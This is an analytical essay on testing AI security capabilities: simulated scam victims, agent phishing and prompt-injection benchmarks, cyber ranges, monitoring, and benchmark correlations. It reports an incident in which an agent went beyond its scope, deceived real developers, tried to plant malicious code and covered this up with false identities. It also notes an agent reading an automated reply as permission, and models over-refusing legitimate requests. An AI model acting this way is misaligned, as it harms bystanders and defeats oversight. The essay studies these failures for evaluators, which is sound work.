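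If this carried over to scams, simulated victims would reveal too much and judges would be too generous, and both errors would make the attacker look more dangerous than it is. But a model's cooperation with a helpful agent is an unreliable guide to how it would respond to a scammer. Most of the scams in Yuan and colleagues' study failed, which suggests that at least some models become wary when a conversation resembles fraud.

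For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar tasks set in online retail. Replacing one simulated user with another changed the tested agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Because the direction of the error depends on the difficulty of the task, it is harder to correct than a constant bias.

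Persuasion is closer to social engineering. In *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025), simulated people's average answers on most measures were higher than those of human participants in earlier studies, but the measures were related to one another in plausible ways. As in the Calder example, a simulation can reproduce a pattern without getting the levels right.

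Even the ranking of models may depend on which simulated victim is used. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared an ordinary model playing the listener with one whose beliefs followed an explicit probabilistic structure. A naive persuader shifted the ordinary model's belief by +0.076 and the structured one's by −0.069. The choice of listener also changed how leading models ranked as persuaders. A judge model rated the structured listener as more human-like (81.3 points against 64.7), but that rating depends on how the judge model represents human behaviour.

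Simulated victims may become less realistic in long conversations. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce the opinion changes of matched human participants. Some could not, and the simulations became less accurate as the opinions moved away from the human starting point. The errors may accumulate, which the paper calls "simulation drift". This could be a particular problem when simulating a romance scam that lasts for weeks.

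A broader objection is that models cannot stand in for human groups at all. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 participants from 16 demographic identities. They argue that models misportray groups because the training text often contains what outsiders think about a group instead of what its members think. Models also flatten groups, giving too little variety within each one. Relatedly, Seshadri and colleagues found that their simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English.

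Flattening can make a phishing simulation wrong about how many employees click, even when its average click rate is correct. Suppose an attacker sends ten messages to each of 100 employees, and one in ten messages gets a click. If everyone has the same 10% chance of clicking each message, about 65 people will click at least once. If ten people always click and the other 90 never do, only ten will.

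The objection is strongest for claims about who is vulnerable. It is weaker for a comparison between two attackers, as long as somebody has checked the ranking against people. Lochstampfor and Roy mention one related check in security, by an earlier project called Bot Wars, which compared its simulated scam dialogues with 179 hours of recordings of human scam-baiters. But scam-baiters deliberately waste scammers' time, so the recordings show how such calls sound and not how often real victims give in.

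*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) describes a method that would suit phishing well. It turns published human studies into experiments that simulated participants can repeat, then checks whether each reported effect appears. Researchers could use the American phishing survey, for example, to test whether simulated participants also open more links and report fewer messages as the personal detail increases. The researchers would have to use models trained before the survey appeared, or the simulated participants might only repeat its findings.

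### When the target is an AI agent

Some people now let AI agents answer messages and make payments for them, and an attacker can try to deceive the agent directly. A benchmark of these attacks doesn't have to show that its victim behaves like a human, because the agent is the actual target. The attacker and the test environment are still artificial.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave agents access to simulated payment, shopping and messaging applications in 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-5.4 played the attacker, for example by pretending to be a relative who needed money. In the easier tasks, the agent could contact the real relative, who would deny the story. In the hardest ones, accomplices controlled those contacts and confirmed the story. An attack succeeded if the application logs recorded an unauthorised payment or a leak of sensitive information, so fluent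 writing could not affect the scoring.

The researchers repeated the tasks with prompt injection, in which the attacker's messages contain instructions meant to override the agent's own. The table gives attack success rates on the Chinese tasks.

| Agent | Deception only | With prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with added safety rules | 0.6% | 45.0% |
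| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% |

Prompt injection made GPT-5.4 much easier to exploit but Claude Opus 4.6 harder, perhaps because the inserted instructions revealed the attack. A few safety rules almost eliminated losses from attacks that used only deception, at least against this attacker, but nearly half of the attacks with prompt injection still worked.

Agents also falsely claimed to have taken actions, such as calling the police. He and colleagues argue that this makes some of the apparent safety superficial. False claims do make an agent unreliable, but an agent that falsely claims to have sent money has still not sent it, so these claims are better treated as a separate fault.

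*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a second benchmark, in which the attacker can support its story with fake images, documents, websites and videos. In one comparison, adding this forged evidence raised attack success from 19.9% to 29.2%, even though the agents checked more of the attacker's claims. Across the seven models in the main test, attack success ranged from 7.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 34.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A low rate doesn't by itself show that an agent is useful, since one that refused every request would score zero. Claude wrongly refused 32.1% of legitimate requests.

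An agent's susceptibility to phishing is distinct from a person's, partly because its owner can change it with a few sentences. No comparable instruction would change a whole workforce's susceptibility as much overnight. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested email agents on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate messages, varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives before it sees any messages. GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of the phishing messages when its instructions put security first, and 97% when they emphasised efficiency.

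Litvak contrasts the 97% with human rates of about 9% to 20% in phishing simulations. The comparison shows how badly a poorly configured agent can fail. It doesn't show that agents are generally easier to fool than people, because the messages were different and he had selected many of the malicious links for being hard to detect.

Agents also make different mistakes from people. Some of Litvak's most effective instructions were to check whether the sender's address matched the link in the message. When an attacker controlled a matching address, detection fell by as much as half. If all 300 of Calder's employees used the same agent with the same instructions, a message that deceived one copy would probably deceive most of the others. If the employees judged the message themselves, they would be much less likely to all make the same mistake, and one of them might warn the SOC.

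The two quantities can also combine. Suppose an agent reads Ines's email first. Let *s* be the probability that it acts on a phishing message itself, *f* the probability that it passes the message on to her, and *a*′ the probability that she then falls for it. The attack gets in with probability

*s* + *f* × *a*′.

With invented values of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.20, the result is 11%. Neither an agent benchmark nor an ordinary phishing experiment can measure *a*′, because Ines may be less suspicious of a message that her agent has already let through.

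## Users, defenders and bystanders in simulated networks

The simulated victims in those tests existed only in a conversation. Ines also signs in every morning, leaves files on a server, and can tell the IT desk that something seems wrong. A cyber range may copy her network in detail, but it rarely includes users like her. In July 2026, an agent that couldn't solve a range by the intended route used its internet connection to find real people outside the test and tried to deceive them.

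### What an empty network leaves out

The fictional company in Zero Energy has separate Windows systems for corporate work, management and research. It also has a single sign-on service, a workstation reserved for administrators, and endpoint protection, software that watches each machine for signs of attack. Help Net Security reports that the company has no employees and none of the forgotten accounts and old systems that build up in a real company.

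Employees would make some parts of an attack easier and others harder. They leave passwords in documents and stay signed in when they go to lunch, which helps an intruder. Their ordinary activity also makes an intruder harder to detect. Suppose an agent causes one alert, and Calder's analysts have time to investigate 20 a day. On a network without employees, they would certainly investigate it. If the 300 employees cause another 99 alerts that day by travelling, forgetting passwords and installing unusual software, and the analysts choose alerts at random, the chance that they investigate the agent's alert falls to 20%.

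AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, had no active defenders or security tooling, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that by May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts, and that AISI was already building harder tests with active defences. Zero Energy followed in December and added only automated protection. Published results for a leading model against defenders who respond are still hard to find.

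Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's own caveat that a real attacker would have to avoid or outpace any security team that was watching. A rough formula shows how much speed might matter. Let *T* be the number of hours an attack takes and *m* the defenders' median time to stop an intruder. If they are equally likely to do so in any hour, the probability that the attack finishes first is

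*c* = 2^(−*T*/*m*).

This is the *c* from the attack on Calder. The table combines times from Zero Energy with two values of *m*. One is the 11 days that intruders typically stayed undetected in 2024, and the other is an invented 8 hours for a very good security operations centre (SOC). The fastest time comes from CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

| Run | Time | *c* if *m* is 11 days | *c* if *m* is 8 hours |
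|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 hours | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | 96% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | 89% | 2% |

All three runs would probably succeed against slow defenders, but the difference between the two models becomes very large against the invented SOC. An empty range provides an estimate of *T* but not of *m*, and that estimate may be too short because an agent has no reason to work quietly when nobody is monitoring the network. The formula also leaves out how noisy the agent is, which would change *m*.

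### Simulated users

Military exercises faced this problem long before evaluations of language models did. *GHOSTS in the Machine* (Updyke, Dobson and colleagues, 2018) presented a system for filling an exercise network with non-player characters, the video game term for characters controlled by software. A program on each workstation acts as its user, and a central server coordinates the programs. Carnegie Mellon University, whose Software Engineering Institute developed GHOSTS, says these simulated users can browse the web, edit office documents, send and answer email, and run commands.

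*GHOSTS NPC Framework*, documentation from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, distinguishes timelines from autonomous characters. A timeline is a script that fixes what a simulated user does and for how long, so testers can repeat the same working day for every model. Autonomous characters behave less predictably, which is more realistic but makes runs harder to compare. *GHOSTS v8.0 Implementation*, from the Belgian research laboratory Cylab, describes a small demonstration in which simulated users produced background activity during an attack while the researchers followed the logs.

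Oesch, Bridges and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, call realistic user behaviour a critical component of a cyber range. Earlier tools imitated network traffic or replayed recorded actions. A replay is realistic in detail, but it can't react when an intruder changes something. The team instead trained generative models of user behaviour.

Background activity also doesn't include anyone the model can deceive. A scripted user who answers every email creates the right traffic, but the answer may not depend on whether the email was convincing. To include someone like Ines, testers would have to let a simulated victim decide what the scripted user does next, including whether to warn the SOC. The range would then have all the problems of simulated victims, because its result would depend on how gullible the testers had made her.

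### Automated and live defenders

The cheapest way to simulate a defender is with a rule, such as one that disconnects a machine when the security software raises a serious alert. The rule behaves identically in every run, but a real analyst might notice things that no rule covers. A language model could also act as the analyst. It would cost little and could run at any hour, but replacing it with a newer version would change the difficulty of the range.

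A live team of analysts is the most realistic choice, but its main drawback is the time it takes. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median length would take about 185 hours. At $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues used for a professional penetration tester, one analyst would cost about $11,000, compared with roughly $2,000 for the model. A team would cost several times more. The analysts would also learn the agent's usual route after a few runs, which would make later runs harder for the agent.

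The dependence on defenders' skill that Sperisen and colleagues warned about affects how testers should spend their money. Suppose defending teams stop an attack half the time on average, but their individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If one team defends in all 12 runs, the standard error of the estimated average is

√(0.20² + (0.25 − 0.20²) / 12) ≈ 0.24.

If 12 teams defend once each, the standard error is √(0.25 / 12) ≈ 0.14. One team defending 12 times would give the same number of runs, but the results would mostly describe that team. Using 12 teams also avoids the problem of a team improving with practice from run to run.

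Sperisen and colleagues also point out that AI may be helping defenders. In a test with only an attacker, every improvement in the models counts as a gain for attackers. If the test included an active defence, testers could give both sides the newer model and see which side benefits more.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI's agents reached real people during an evaluation that compared an existing range with a new one. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

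According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and recover a final flag. The prompt listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. It included no rules on how the agents could use the internet.

Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

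Most of the actions came from a single run. After the intended methods failed, Mythos 5 searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found an open-source project whose name matched a keyword from the range's fictional setting. It wrongly concluded that the project could lead it back into the range. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a 34-hour attempt to add malicious code to the project. The agent researched two developers, neither connected with AISI, and submitted the code with a genuine bug fix.

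A member of the public found the code suspicious and tested it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment and looked for credentials, but never retrieved any. The person then warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, edited its earlier work to make it look harmless, and used a second false identity to claim that an independent user had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It also sent messages and files to the developers under invented names. The project's maintainer rejected the code.

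The maintainer was both a target of this attack and a bystander who had never been part of the test. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases people's vigilance narrowly prevented it.

In another run, Mythos 5 left an access token on GitHub, which hosted the project, with instructions for other agents. The Hacker News reports that agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, used the token in three other runs. The decisions to go outside the range in the ten runs were therefore not all independent. Mythos 5 went outside the range in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but AISI doesn't present these numbers as a comparison of the models, and it isn't clear that the conditions matched.

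AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

### Why it happened

In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope. A near-impossible task may lead a model to use methods its testers would not allow. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside the permitted scope.

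The prompt also had no instruction against social engineering. AISI says such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is supposed to make a model act as its developers intend. That assumption now looks like an understandable mistake, since AISI had never seen a model target real people in this way.

Internet access had been a reasonable risk with weaker models, and AISI admits that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. According to The Hacker News, AISI had planned since April to restrict which sites agents could reach, but gave priority to building harder ranges. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised to learn that the agents had no network restrictions. Given this lack of restrictions and the disabled classifiers, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

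A similar accident happened at Irregular. The firm told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. As in the earlier incident, an invented name led an agent to someone real. The fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the site.

### What the agent understood

AISI could not say in August whether Mythos 5 knew it was dealing with real people. The model's reasoning contained evidence for both answers. At one point it ruled out a different attack because that attack might cause real harm. Yet shortly before submitting the malicious code, it concluded that GitHub was probably real. AISI had only summaries of the reasoning at that stage, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

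In a later study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had access to the full reasoning. They recreated the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary to save space, and the researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the agent continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

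After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced attacks to 3 of 25 samples, which is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 30%.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion allowed it to carry on. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such files too. In general,

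new odds = old odds × P(evidence if simulated) / P(evidence if real),

so evidence that is equally likely in both cases should leave the odds where they were. The researchers found plenty of clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and none that the maintainer was real. Random mistakes would probably have gone in both directions.

An obvious weakness of the replays is that the maintainer really was simulated. An agent that noticed this might have continued because it correctly believed that nobody could get hurt. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because of this problem. The explanation is less convincing for Mythos 5, which said the opposite when asked. For some models, though, the results depended on the wording of the question. When asked about harm, six of the seven models tested often said that an attack would cause it and then attacked. When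 asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Anthropic ran its own replays and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as AISI's study. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that an explicit warning about real people, inserted before the attack began, reduced the share of replays in which Mythos 5 started it from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model abandoned it in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this tendency to continue "momentum". Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that three other models started the attack in 0 to 13% of replays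 from the same point.

Anthropic's 13% and AISI's 100% conflict less than they appear to. AISI edited the summary when the agent had already prepared the code and was about to submit it, so the agent may have been more inclined to continue. Even then, an explicit prohibition stopped most attacks, while facts about the maintainer stopped none.

Both analyses come from organisations with a stake in the result, because AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model. AISI announced in August that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review. In October it was still sharing the transcripts with METR, so there was no outside assessment yet.

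### The September simulations

In September 2026, AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attempt a similar attack, this time in a simulation without internet access. The model could create false identities, submit code to simulated developers and argue with their security reviews. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes a run in which a simulated reviewer was deceived and approved the malicious code.

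Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. These percentages would fit 14, 3 and 0 of 48 runs. If those were the counts, the 95% interval for the difference between the first two models' rates would run from about 8 to 37 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as 6%.

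These rates depend partly on the simulated developers. A more suspicious reviewer would have lowered them even if the model were just as willing to attack, and the one real maintainer in the July incident refused. For a safety test, a better measure is probably the share of runs in which the model *tries* to deceive someone, since that depends less on how the simulated person responds.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The simulation also used this reply as a stand-in for the operator, but it was a poor one, because the reply didn't depend on the question and a real operator might have said no.

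AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of the results. A model that recognises that the developers are simulated may behave worse than it otherwise would because nothing is at stake, or better because it suspects its conduct is being tested. AISI says only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

### Protecting bystanders

Nobody read Mythos 5's messages before they reached the developers, whereas the German phishing researchers had read theirs beforehand. AISI didn't know the developers would be involved, so nobody could have consented on their behalf either.

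A clear statement of scope is the simplest protection, and the replays suggest that it should come early and forbid actions outright. But it isn't reliable. When AISI reworded the September instructions so that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Banning social engineering also makes the test less informative about real attackers, who don't follow such a ban.

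Testers can avoid that loss by putting simulated employees inside the range and allowing the agent to deceive them. This measures social engineering without giving the agent a reason to look for people elsewhere. But simulated people may make the other problem worse. An agent that often meets them in tests has some reason to assume that the next person is simulated too, which is the mistake Mythos 5 made. Testers therefore have a reason to combine simulated people with limits that do not depend on the agent's judgement.

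The most direct of these is to remove the internet connection, as AISI did for Zero Energy. Anthropic notes that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, and AISI says testers must now justify it case by case. A local copy of common tools would meet the original need for access, but the agent could not look up public information as a human attacker could. Disconnection can also fail, as it did in the July attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation that was supposed to be sealed.

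AISI is also building live monitoring, in which a second model checks each action before it takes effect. In July, general security monitoring raised the alarm only after the agent had contacted people. Checking actions is difficult in a cyber evaluation because permitted and forbidden actions both look like attacks. Even if the monitor wrongly stops only one action in a thousand, about 86% of 2,000-action runs will have at least one false alarm, and someone has to decide each time whether to continue.

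A monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning can also fail if the agent has convinced itself that its actions are acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues point to an earlier incident in which Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason. Such reasoning is less likely to mislead a monitor that checks where messages are sent. If a test takes place entirely inside a range, any attempt to contact an address outside it is a reason to stop the run, whatever the agent believes about the person at the other end.

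## How reasoning benchmarks relate to security tasks

Reasoning benchmarks are sets of problems, often in mathematics, science or code, that take several steps of inference to solve. AI companies publish scores on them for most new models. They are much cheaper to run than tests that use cyber ranges, live defenders or human subjects, and they put no bystanders at risk. If benchmark scores predicted how well a model does at security tasks, evaluators could skip some of the expensive tests. Good models tend to score well on both, but that may only be because some models are better than others at nearly everything.

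### What the tasks demand

Security tasks draw on domain knowledge, multi-step inference, tool use, search under uncertainty and judgement about people, in very different proportions.

| Demand | Mathematics problem | CTF task | Alert investigation | Deceptive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | mathematics | software and its common flaws | log formats, attackers' methods, the company's habits | the target's job and how colleagues write to one another |
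| Multi-step inference | long | long | often short | short at each reply |
| Tool use | optional | constant | constant | little |
| Search under uncertainty | for a method | for a flaw that certainly exists | for evidence that may not exist | for what the target believes |
| Judgement about people | none | hardly any | some | most of the task |

A CTF task resembles a mathematics problem in that a solution exists and a wrong attempt usually wastes only time, whereas a security alert may be a false alarm. When the analyst at Calder Optics saw the unusual sign-in on the fourth night, his mistake was not checking whether any salesman was abroad. If none was, he could easily have inferred that somebody else had the password. SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, from the research arm of a security company, argues that exam-style tests omit this part of the work, because somebody has already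 chosen the question and the evidence.

When a model tries to deceive someone in conversation, it can't take back a message that made the person suspicious, and the person may not reveal their suspicion. Reasoning scores should therefore predict capture-the-flag (CTF) results best and success at deception worst, though this is only a guess based on the nature of the tasks.

A model's domain knowledge can also vary independently of its general ability. *CyberCertBench* (2026) tested models on questions from professional security certificates. The best models scored almost perfectly on general IT security, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed on ISA/IEC 62443, a standard for industrial control systems. It scored 81%, higher than the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. An agent that can look up the standard would depend less on recall.

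### CyberSOCEval

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests malware analysis and threat intelligence, two parts of a defender's job. For malware analysis, the researchers ran malicious Windows programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. The model received the record and answered multiple-choice questions about it. For threat intelligence, the model read page images of published reports on attackers and their methods, then answered questions that required it to combine facts from the report. Llama models drafted nearly all the questions, and security experts checked every one.

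| Part | Questions | Models' scores | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis | 609 | 23–34% | 0.6–4.3% |
| Threat intelligence | 588 | 43–53% | 1.7–2.9% |

These malware scores come from the November 2025 revision, made after Microsoft staff found a bug. SentinelLABS quotes lower scores from before the correction, ranging from the teens to the high 20s.

A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct option and no wrong one. If a model judged each of nine options correctly 88% of the time, independently, it would answer only about 32% of the questions perfectly (0.88⁹ ≈ 0.32). A model could therefore score about 30% and still understand most of a record, although an analyst who relied on it would have to check its answers.

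Models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, do much better than other models in mathematics and code. Deason and colleagues expected the same in security but found no comparable advantage. They attribute this to the models having had little training in reasoning about security.

That may be right, but the comparison can't establish it, because the researchers tested different models at their default settings, and those models also differ in size, age and training data. A better test would vary how long the same model reasons. Some of the errors also had little to do with reasoning. Models scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher on the threat-intelligence questions when they received the report as text instead of images, and longer reasoning doesn't help much if a model has misread the page.

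The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) offers some support for the explanation. It reports that a small security-trained model scored 75.3% at matching vulnerabilities to their underlying weaknesses and was competitive with much larger models. But the model's training added security knowledge as well as practice in reasoning, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

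### Extra effort with 2026 models

There seem to be no published CyberSOCEval scores for 2026 models. The nearest evidence is in *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), which tested AI agents on Cybench and on a defensive test, Boss of the SOC (BOTS). In BOTS, the agent searches a fictional company's security logs to answer 31 questions about two attacks. It earns more points for harder questions and loses points for using hints.

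This study compares GPT-5.5 at two reasoning settings, a comparison that CyberSOCEval lacked. High reasoning effort made almost no difference to the model's score, which was 81.4% of the BOTS points compared with 81.0% at the standard setting, while the cost rose from $56 to $65.

Kassianik and colleagues also replayed each run, counting any question on which the agent spent more than $0.80 as failed. The table shows how many percentage points the agents gained from the higher spending limit, normally $2.10. The money paid for commands and searches as well as reasoning.

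| Model | Gain on Cybench | Gain on BOTS |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |

The researchers conclude that extra spending helps more with CTF tasks than with investigations. The evidence for this is mixed. GPT-5.5 shows the opposite pattern, and Claude Opus 4.8 already had 91.3% of the BOTS points at $0.80, so it had little left to gain. DeepSeek v4 Flash supports the conclusion best because it had plenty of room to improve, yet its BOTS score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9% even when the researchers doubled its spending limit to $4.20.

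DeepSeek made about 48 tool calls per attempt at a BOTS question, while Claude made about six. Kassianik and colleagues say that extra money often paid for more searches after an agent had already overlooked the important field in the logs. On a CTF task, by contrast, an agent can still find the flag after many failed attempts.

### Correlations across models

To find out whether reasoning scores predict security scores, researchers can correlate the two across many models.

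Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. The benchmarks covered fields such as mathematics and coding, but not security. The median correlation between their rankings was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields.

*Safetywashing* (2024) found that general capability correlated strongly with accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, at 0.88 for base models and 0.86 for chat models. The paper reports these correlations as negative because it treats ignorance of hazardous facts as the better score. Correlations with parts of CyberSecEval 2, an earlier Meta benchmark, were mostly weaker, but several of those parts measured whether a model behaves safely rather than how skilled it is.

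Berriche, Shalby and colleagues tested ten models on 23 question-based security tasks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026). Using principal component analysis, which summarises a large table of results with a few underlying scores, they found that a single score per model accounted for 95% of the variation. For benchmarks in general, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites a figure of about 80%. Berriche and colleagues didn't include any reasoning benchmarks, so their single score could represent general ability, security knowledge or both.

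Even so, the models' rankings sometimes differed between similar tasks. On two tests of judging vulnerability severity, the rank agreement (Kendall's tau) was only 0.29. If there were no ties, 29 of the 45 pairs of models came out in the same order on both tests and 16 in the opposite order. Berriche and colleagues attribute such disagreements largely to incompatible scoring rules.

Technical faults in benchmarks can affect reasoning models in particular. One benchmark cut off each response at the first line break, while Qwen3.6 was still writing the reasoning that precedes its answer. Fixing this and related settings raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. Another benchmark allowed only five tokens per answer, fewer than the minimum GPT-5.4's provider accepted, so every request failed and the model scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. Anyone who correlated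 the original scores with mathematics results would have wrongly concluded that models that reason well can be very poor at security tasks.

Refusals distort scores in a similar way. In Kassianik and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench task and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol first scored 9.4%, then 87.2% in a later run after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account.

### Why a high correlation may reflect overall quality

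A large, recent, expensively trained model will usually beat a small, old one at mathematics, security and translation. If a study includes both kinds of model, scores on almost any two benchmarks will correlate. Epoch AI warns that this applies to its own figures, because models released years apart rank in a similar order on nearly every benchmark.

Kassianik and colleagues' results show how much a correlation between benchmarks can depend on which models are included, although both of their benchmarks, Cybench and BOTS, are security tests. Thirteen models ran on Cybench with the $2.10 limit and did not refuse most of the tasks, using the later runs for the three GPT-5.6 models. The correlation between Cybench and BOTS scores is 0.86 across these 13 models. It falls to 0.36 without the three weakest on Cybench, with a 95% interval from about −0.35 to 0.81. Claude Opus 4.8 ranks seventh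 of the 13 on Cybench and first on BOTS. A company choosing among the leading models for its SOC would therefore learn little from their CTF scores.

Partial correlation estimates how closely two scores are related among models of the same general quality. Let 1 stand for reasoning, 2 for security and 3 for a general index of ability. Then

*r*₁₂.₃ = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₃) / √((1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²)).

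Suppose that reasoning and security correlate at 0.90, and that their correlations with the general index are 0.95 and 0.92. These values are invented, but they are close to the high correlations that Epoch AI finds between its own index and individual benchmarks. The result is

(0.90 − 0.95 × 0.92) / √((1 − 0.95²)(1 − 0.92²)) = 0.026 / 0.122 ≈ 0.21.

The reasoning score alone accounts for 81% of the variation in security scores (0.90²). Once the general index is taken into account, the reasoning score explains only about 4.5% of the remaining variation (0.21²). Someone who knows a model's general index would therefore learn little more about its security score from its mathematics results.

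However, this estimate is sensitive to small changes in the first correlation. If that correlation were 0.88 instead of 0.90, the partial correlation would be 0.05, and if it were 0.92, 0.38. With 20 models, the 95% interval around 0.21 would run from about −0.27 to 0.61.

A low partial correlation also wouldn't show that reasoning is unimportant for security. General indices include reasoning benchmarks, so controlling for the index removes some of the variation in reasoning ability. The ordinary correlation may be good enough for a rough forecast of a new model's security score if that model resembles the ones in the study.

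It is also unclear why one general score works so well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes a "deep" explanation, that models have a single underlying ability, from a "contingent" one, that scores rise together only because companies work on many skills at once. If the contingent explanation is right, a company that concentrated on security could break the pattern. Something similar has happened on a small scale with Claude models, many of which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes as strong at coding but weak at mathematics and vision for their general level.

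Epoch AI also publishes a separate index for cybersecurity, which uses 34 additional security benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales this index and the general one to grow at the same overall pace, so sudden jumps are more informative than whether the two rise in step. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity (90% interval 3 to 13 months). That lead could reflect a particular strength in security or a much better model overall. The estimate mostly concerns a model's ability to attack, because only one of the benchmarks behind it deals explicitly with defence.

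### Test answers in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test answers in a model's training data, inflates scores. It can also strengthen correlations between mathematics and security scores, because a model trained on more of the public internet may have seen more answers to both kinds of question.

Security benchmarks are especially likely to test models on material they saw in training. *MiST* (2026), which describes a way of training models for security work, notes that benchmarks often take their examples from the same public material as the training data. Its developers therefore removed overlapping records at several stages. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that models may have memorised older collections of vulnerable code, and that clues in artificial examples can reveal the type of flaw before a model has analysed the code. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* raises the related problem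 of offensive tests whose solutions are already known.

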